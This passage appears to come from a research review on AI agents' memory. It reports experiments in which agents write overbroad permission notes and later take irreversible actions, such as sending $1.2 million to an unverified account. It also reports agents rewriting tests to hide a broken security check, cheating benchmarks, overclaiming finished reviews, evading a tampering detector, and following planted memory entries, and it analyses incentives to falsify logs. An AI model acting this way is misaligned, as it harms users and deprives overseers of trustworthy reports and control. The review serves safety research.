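where γ is the discount factor and each step is worth at most 1. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at first, 0.07 at step 20 and the maximum of 10 from step 67. Discounting causes the growth. A loss of 10 that begins 66 steps from now counts as less than 0.01 today, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may accept a change that will ruin it by then. If the agent optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs about the world, the possible loss does not grow with time. These are worst cases, and Tětek and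 colleagues do not predict that real agents will do so badly.

For language models, the most doubtful assumption is that the agent knows what each modification will do. A model that writes a note would have to predict how it will interpret the note in tasks it has not yet seen.

### Harmless chores, dangerous notes

In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes an agent writes during harmless work lead to harm elsewhere. An agent first did one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to ask, using one of six phrasings. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note. The 20 chores and six phrasings gave 120 sessions per model.

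In a fresh session, the software loaded the note and the agent received a simulated high-stakes task. In 200 scenarios, the agent could discover a reason to ask the user before acting. In another 100, nobody was available to ask, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. Taking an irreversible action without first asking the user or running the check counted as unsafe. The agent's instructions in these sessions included a reminder to be careful with irreversible actions.

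Without notes, Sonnet-4.6 and Opus-4.7 acted unsafely in under 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet-4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus-4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task. In one case, Sonnet-4.6 had deleted some benchmark results and written a note that the user did not want it to ask before acting. Later a user asked it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Sonnet-4.6 questioned the account in all ten runs without the note and applied the configuration in all ten runs with it. Only m differed between the two sets of runs, since the weights and the task were the same.

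Liang and colleagues also gave the agents the raw transcript of the chore instead of a note. The table shows the share of unsafe runs in the 200 scenarios where the agent could ask the user.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet-4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Opus-4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Sonnet-5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Opus-4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
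| Fable-5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

Each model read only what it had written itself, so the differences between models reflect both how they write and how they read.

### Writing too broadly and reading too broadly

Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can go wrong. In write-time overgeneralisation, the agent writes a note that covers more than the user meant, like Note B. In read-time overgeneralisation, it applies a memory beyond its stated scope, for example by reading Note A and then changing the payment account without asking. If nine of ten later tasks don't involve the scratch folder, an agent that follows its notes literally goes wrong in all nine with Note B and in none of them with Note A.

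The notes models write often record broader permission than the user gave. Liang and colleagues had a language model rate 599 notes on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. It rated 93% of the notes broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average.

Models also interpret instructions too broadly when reading them from memory. A transcript contains the original instruction in context, so writing cannot have broadened it, yet transcripts still raised the rate of unsafe actions. In scenarios with a single item to deal with, Sonnet-4.6 and Opus-4.7 acted unsafely 4 to 20 times as often with notes as with transcripts. In other scenarios, the agent had to apply a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful, and Sonnet-4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time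 with either kind of memory. Liang and colleagues do not know why batches are different.

Notes also affected the models' judgement of users' work. After users in distress asked for kindness, Sonnet-4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. After users complained that lenient feedback had hurt them, Opus-4.7 reported flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

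In the third set of experiments, agents repaired ten outdated software tests. The code was correct and the agents could not edit it, so changing the test was the right repair, and many recorded this as a procedure. Liang and colleagues then used 50 cases where the test was correct and the code contained a broken safeguard. Sonnet-5 hid the defect in 82% of runs with its notes, compared with 3% without memory and 1% with transcripts. One defect gave administrator rights to users with an unknown role, and the five Claude models hid it in 33 of 60 runs with notes. In 30 of these, the new test required the faulty behaviour, so it would fail if anyone fixed the code.

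They also used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from the ten repairs raised Opus-4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The increase was 19 percentage points for Opus-4.7, 16 for Sonnet-5 and 4 for Sonnet-4.6. Fable-5's rate went from 18% to 19%. These rates count runs that reached the limit of 300 messages as honest. Among the runs that finished, Fable-5's rate rose from 22% to 34%, although the notes may also have affected which runs finished.

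None of these agents needed a motive to change itself. They resemble Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agents, which modify themselves without foreseeing the effect on their later choices.

The experiments do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. Liang and colleagues scripted the chores, built the high-stakes scenarios to expose the problem, and chose tasks outside the scope of the notes. The software loaded one short memory in full, while a working agent may have to find a note among hundreds. Five of the six models came from Anthropic, though the sixth, GPT-5.6, also acted unsafely more often with notes.

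### Safeguards for kept notes

An obvious remedy is for agents to record which task and occasion each permission covers and who gave it. Some evidence suggests that this would help. Sonnet-4.6 wrote fewer standing rules when its memory already contained a long, harmless description of the user, and its average rate of unsafe actions fell from 80% to 53%. But GPT-5.6 wrote standing rules in only 15% of its permission notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, and its notes still raised the rate of unsafe actions in all four comparisons. Notes at the lower levels of the breadth scale led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for notes at the top level. Many of the narrower notes were probably still broader than the instruction, so this comparison does not test perfectly scoped notes. The transcripts are closer to such a test, and in most cases they reduced the harm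 without removing it.

Versioning would let an agent or its owner restore an earlier version of the memory. Lam and colleagues propose keeping a permanent log of raw observations alongside the editable memory and using it to correct the memory every N steps. If each update adds an error of at most 0.01, the total could reach 1 after 100 updates, but with a correction every 20 updates it would stay near 0.2. This assumes that each correction leaves only a small fixed error, and Lam and colleagues offer the claim as a hypothesis to test. They also propose a gate that rejects any update that contradicts a set of protected facts. Note B contradicts no fact about the world, so the gate would catch it only if the protected set included a rule about asking first. Lam and colleagues warn that strict checks would slow the agent down and might block real changes, such as a user's new address.

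Experiments with the success-story algorithm provide evidence that undoing changes can help, but they covered only mazes and simple calculations, and reward was the only test. Restoring old notes does not bring back money that an agent has already sent. If the agent has used a bad note to write others, someone has to find those too. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on repairing these derived notes or on what happens once the agent starts learning again.

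Another approach is to control when a note can influence an action. Chen and colleagues separate permission to store something from the authority to act on it, so an agent could remember that a user dislikes interruptions without treating this as approval for a payment. Liang and colleagues suggest that software should ask the user before an agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference, but they have not tested this. An instruction to the model is evidently not enough, since the agents in their experiments already had one. A check outside the model could block the payment whatever the notes contained, as long as it classified the payment as irreversible. It would also bring back some of the interruptions the user wanted to avoid.

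A person reading the notes would catch some bad ones, but ratings of the notes' breadth did not reliably predict which ones led to unsafe actions. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend judging any safeguard by what agents do. Before accepting a new note, an owner could apply their method by running the agent on simulated high-stakes tasks with and without the note and comparing the results.

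## When does an agent gain by falsifying its own memory?

An agent has a reason to falsify its memory only if a misleading entry would bring it more reward than an accurate one. A misleading entry never does so if the agent's reward depends on the world and the agent will use its notes well. A cart that clears its bit too early, or an agent that sincerely records a broader permission than its user gave, also writes something false, but by mistake.

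### The value of an accurate note

Suppose an agent must decide in a later session whether to delete some old files. It earns 10 for deleting them if a backup exists, loses 50 if one does not, and earns nothing for keeping them. The chance of a backup is 80%. Without a note about whether a backup exists, the agent expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 from deleting, so it keeps the files and earns 0. With an accurate note, it deletes the files only when a backup exists and earns 8 on average. A false note could only make it destroy files that have no backup or keep files that it could safely delete.

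The statistician I. J. Good proved the general result in 1967. Write P(E) for the probability of observation E and U(a | E) for the expected reward of act a given E. Then

Σ P(E) · max U(a | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) · U(a | E)

where the sums run over observations and the maxima over acts. The left side is the expected reward of looking first and then choosing, and the right side is that of choosing without looking. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that looks can still choose the same act every time. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best whatever the agent observes.

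This covers the search for new evidence. Good extended it to evidence the agent already has by treating that evidence as a record and consulting the record as another observation, as Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. An external memory is literally a record that the agent consults. Torsell also traces a closely related argument to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

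The argument carries over from reading to writing if the writer and the later reader want the same things. A reader who knows the truth picks the best available act, so a false entry can only lead to an equally good or worse one. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* points out that Good's proof assumes the later self updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility, and that knowing the answer does not itself change what an act is worth. The last assumption fails for a crime novel, because a reader who learns the villain's name in advance enjoys the book less. Someone planning to reread a favourite crime novel would therefore gain by losing their memory of the plot.

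### Memory in a causal diagram

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use diagrams of cause and effect to work out what an agent has reason to influence. Influencing something can help the agent only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. If every path from there to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, its only reason to influence the thing is to make it more informative. The diagrams have no separate node for an external memory, but one is easy to add:

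first action → memory → later action → world → reward

The first action also affects the world directly. Memory affects reward only through what the agent does later, so the agent has a reason to keep the memory informative and no reason to falsify it, which agrees with Good's argument. Three changes to the diagram can give it a reason:

- An evaluator calculates the reward from the memory, which adds an arrow from memory to reward.
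- Other people or programs read the memory and respond to it, which adds an arrow from memory to world.
- The later self has different aims, so the later action no longer counts as the agent's own.

A diagram can rule an incentive out but cannot prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible.

### When the evaluator reads the log

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 10 for a piece of work, minus 1 for effort, while writing a false entry in its log subtracts nothing. The table shows the agent's net reward.

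| What the agent does | Evaluator reads the world | Evaluator reads the log |
|---|---|---|
| Works and logs it | 9 | 9 |
| Works without logging it | 9 | −1 |
| Logs work it has not done | 0 | 10 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who reads only the log gives the agent a reward of 10 for either honest work or a false entry. Doing the work subtracts 1 from the agent's payoff, so the agent gains 1 by writing the false entry instead.

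Spot checks can reverse this. If the evaluator checks the world with probability p and pays nothing for an entry that turns out to be false, the false entry is worth 10(1 − p), and working pays better once p is above 10%. If the work cost 8 instead of 1, the evaluator would have to check more than 80% of entries. A fine of 30 for each false entry found would lower that threshold to 20%. Occasional checks therefore deter false entries much better when the work is easy than when it is hard, unless the fines are large.

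In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analysed a more extreme case. Their "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. Each action has one part that affects the world and another that programs the box. They considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power:

- A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show it the maximum reward at every step.
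- A goal-seeking agent shows itself observations that satisfy its goal, if that is quicker than achieving it.
- A prediction-seeking agent, which earns utility for correct predictions, shows itself something easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, avoids constant use of the box because its own made-up observations teach it nothing about the world outside.

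Ring and Orseau calculate that the reward-seeking agent will use a box by the time it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box existing, where r is the average reward it expects without the box and the maximum reward is 1. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two thirds, so the agent does not have to be certain that the box exists. They give informal arguments for most of these conclusions instead of full proofs.

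A log that determines reward works like a small delusion box, since the agent writes the log and the evaluator rewards it for what the log contains. How much the agent loses by falsifying the log depends on what else it uses the log for. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent can alter the reward signal and leave its other observations intact, while their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to give up accurate observations of the world. Everitt and colleagues similarly argue that an agent has less incentive to tamper with observations it shares with the reward function, because it may need the information that tampering would destroy. An agent that keeps separate files for itself and the evaluator can falsify the evaluator's file without misleading itself.

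### Other readers and later selves

Even if no evaluator scores the memory, its contents can affect how people treat the agent. Suppose an agent has failed at a task, and an accurate record of the failure would let it earn 5 instead of 3 on its next task. If it keeps that record, the owner reads it and gives the next task to another agent, so the honest agent earns nothing. It would have earned 3 by leaving the failure out, or 5 if it also kept an accurate private record. An owner who assigned the task regardless of recorded failures would remove this incentive, because the agent would then earn 5 with an accurate record and only 3 without one.

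Everitt and colleagues exclude cases like this by assuming that the agent's reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent was inclined to cooperate. Memory files that users and other agents can open are not private in this sense.

An agent has a different reason to lie when its later self has other aims. Suppose the agent with the old files knows only that there is an 80% chance of a backup and cannot check. It values deleting the files at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so it would rather keep them. But under the later session's instructions, losing the files counts as a loss of 5 instead of 50. If the agent writes "80% chance of a backup", its later self expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 from deleting the files and deletes them. If it writes "no backup", its later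 self keeps them, and the writer is better off by 2 on its own values.

The same lie would help if the later self had the same aims but tended to read "80%" as "certainly". Agents do sometimes misuse true information about their past. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that agents with a memory of earlier successes and failures could adopt shortcuts associated with past success, even where these no longer served the user. In one set of tests, language models sometimes acted unsafely with this kind of memory but never did without memory. An agent that foresaw this misuse would have a reason to leave out true entries, although nothing in these tests suggests that the agents foresaw it.

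### Scoring the future by the present reward function

The definition of success may be stored in a file that the agent can edit. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the danger with a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Walking past the user corrects the function, but the agent can also change it directly by stepping on certain tiles.

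One remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed for programs that can rewrite their own code. At step k, an ordinary agent tries to maximise the rewards that later versions of the function will give. With this remedy, it maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world at a later time t and Θₖ is the reward function as it stands now. Rewriting the function then brings no reward in itself. What the agent does next depends on whether it takes into account that its later selves will follow the changed function.

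| Kind of agent | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the function to reward both objects, then collects both |
| Uses its present function and foresees that its later selves may use another | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and plans as if its later selves will too | Does not avoid the user or change the function, and collects diamonds |

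The agent in the second row resists correction for the same reason the "realistic" chess program left its utility function alone. The agent in the third row accepts correction, but it would also do nothing to protect its reward function from accidents. Both results require that the reward function is private and that it scores the state of the world regardless of later reward functions. The result for the agent that avoids the user also requires that changes to the function reveal nothing useful about what will happen.

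Scoring the future with the present reward function does not stop an agent from writing false log entries. If that function gives a reward of 10 for every entry marked "done", it also gives 10 for a false one. Ring and Orseau note that Schmidhuber's design would not keep an agent from using the delusion box either.

Bill Hibbard's remedy for this second problem is to calculate reward from what the agent believes about the world instead of from what it observes. An agent that has just logged work it did not do knows that the work is still undone, so the false entry adds no reward. Everitt and colleagues add that the agent must judge the future by its current way of forming beliefs, that the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, and that the agent must sometimes be able to observe whether the task is complete. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*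 concedes that the agent needs an accurate model of the world, but argues that an agent without one has simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

This remedy may fail for a language-model agent that relies on notes. Once the software clears its context, the agent may read its own false entry and believe it. If the reward depends on what the agent believes at that point, the agent still gains by writing the false entry.

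Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that try to satisfy the user's real aims and treat all feedback as evidence about them. Such an agent gains nothing by forging feedback if it knows it did so, because forged feedback provides no evidence about those aims. But it may press the user too hard for information, or ignore a genuine correction that it wrongly considers uninformative.

### Ratings for actions the agent did not take

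*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) changes how the agent collects feedback. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and it learns only from the rating.

Suppose the supervisor gives working a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. An ordinary agent sees 1 after working and 10 after tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose a decoupled agent tampers half the time. When it asks about working, the rating averages 1 + 5 = 6, and when it asks about tampering, the rating averages 0 + 5 = 5. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so working still averages 1 more than tampering.

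Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world in which the agent collects apples. The agent receives feedback through a pair of blocks, and the distance between them represents the feedback value. The blocks are an external memory, and the agent can change the value by pushing them. An episode counted as tampering if the value the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

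| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning from decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
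| Ordinary reinforcement learning with rewards the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The detector failed because it often missed small movements, and the agent it monitored learned to move each block a little at a time.

Much of the improvement came from learning from approval. An agent trained this way seeks approval only for its current step, so it has no reason to set up a chance to tamper later. The agent still moved the blocks when it met them on its way to the apples, and decoupling reduced this further. Most of the figures come from two training runs, and the supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge the long-term consequences of each action.

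The guarantee holds only if tampering shifts every rating by the same amount, and a false log entry may not do that. If an agent writes that all its tests have passed, a supervisor who believes it will rate submitting the work higher and running the tests again lower. The false entry changes which action gets the better rating, and decoupling does not correct for that. No method can learn from feedback that tampering can change arbitrarily. For example, if an agent always replaced its rating with the same number, it would have nothing to learn from.

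### What agents have been doing

An agent with an incentive to falsify its memory also needs access to the record and the ability to work out what the evaluator scores. Even then, it may not falsify anything. Studies of language-model agents from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure behaviour and leave the reasons for it less clear.

Whether agents break the rules to get a better score depends heavily on the opportunities a task gives them. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), most runs on one task did so, but no run by any agent did on a set of competition mathematics problems. Models also differed when they had the same opportunities. GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 violations per run and Kimi K3 0.8, nearly always by writing training examples from the test questions. Two GPT models averaged 0.3 and 0.1, mostly by repeating the same procedure with different random numbers and keeping the best result.

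*BenchShield* (2026) describes behavior closer to falsifying a log. Of 456 agent runs on benchmarks, 314 contained at least one attempt to exploit the scoring. In the most common sequences, the agent first gained control of something the evaluation relied on, then used it to affect the score. Agents usually did legitimate work before this, so inspecting the workspace at the start or the answer at the end would not have caught them. These figures come from one collection of benchmark runs and don't measure how often agents do this in ordinary work.

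Inaccurate reports are also common when agents are not attacking the scoring system. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents sets of files to review. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread. In 59% to 96% of these runs, depending on the model, the agent then claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap in its report. Agents that overclaimed also missed more of the defects that the researchers had planted. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a benchmark of research agents in which about 80% of the inspected cases contained made-up or invalid experimental results.

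A false entry harms an agent least in a final report, because the agent will not have to rely on it later. But a false report does not prove that the agent was after a reward. It may have lost track of what it had done or followed the usual form of such reports. *Beyond fabrication* describes cases that are harder to excuse, in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best results with little or no mention of the selection, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of the practice.

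To test whether the incentive causes the behaviour, researchers would have to keep the task the same and change only what the evaluator reads. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) has a suitable design. In one condition, the score comes from an evaluation program that the agent can edit, and in another, from a protected copy, like the two columns of the log example. If the model is no longer learning, the comparison can show the incentive's effect only if the model can tell which program produces its score. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) makes the behaviour easier to measure by planting opportunities to cheat in an agent's files, so that software can detect when the agent uses one.

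Designers can also make false entries harder to write. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that progress records store each result with its evidence and list unfinished checks separately. A correction should name the claim it revises. An agent can easily invent the claim "tests passed", but the claim is easier to check if the entry must include the test program's output. This helps only if the agent cannot forge the output as easily as the claim, so the testing software should write the output directly to the record.

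### Entries planted by outsiders

Removing an agent's incentive to falsify its own memory does not stop someone else from falsifying it. To recognise such a forgery, the agent can look for recorded actions that it would never have taken, but Orseau and Ring argue that this works badly for agents whose behaviour is predictable. Even if a reward-seeking agent has a reliable clock, an environment can forge its history any number of times without leaving such a clue. A knowledge-seeking agent is harder to predict, so an environment can fool it only a limited number of times.

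Acting unpredictably can also protect an agent's reward. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that repeatedly resets an agent's memory to the same state and rewards the agent only if its action differs from its earlier one. With two possible actions, an agent that always responds to the same memory in the same way gets no reward, while one that chooses at random with equal probability is rewarded half the time.

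In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) measured how real agents respond to planted entries. They put three kinds of unwanted instruction into the memory files of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, then gave the agents ordinary tasks. The table shows averages over the three kinds, with ten trials of each.

| Model | Followed the planted entry in a single session | Entry still in memory after three sessions |
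|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 63.3% | 86.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 30.0% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.0% | 73.3% |

Untrusted outside material rarely led agents to overwrite their own memory files, so the main danger came from entries already there. GPT-5.2 was less safe than its low success rate suggests, because it accepted one kind of instruction as legitimate even though it did not carry it out. Opus 4.7 often recognised a planted entry and refused to follow it, but it usually left the entry in the file and asked the user whether to delete it. If the user then switched to a weaker model, that model might follow the entry.
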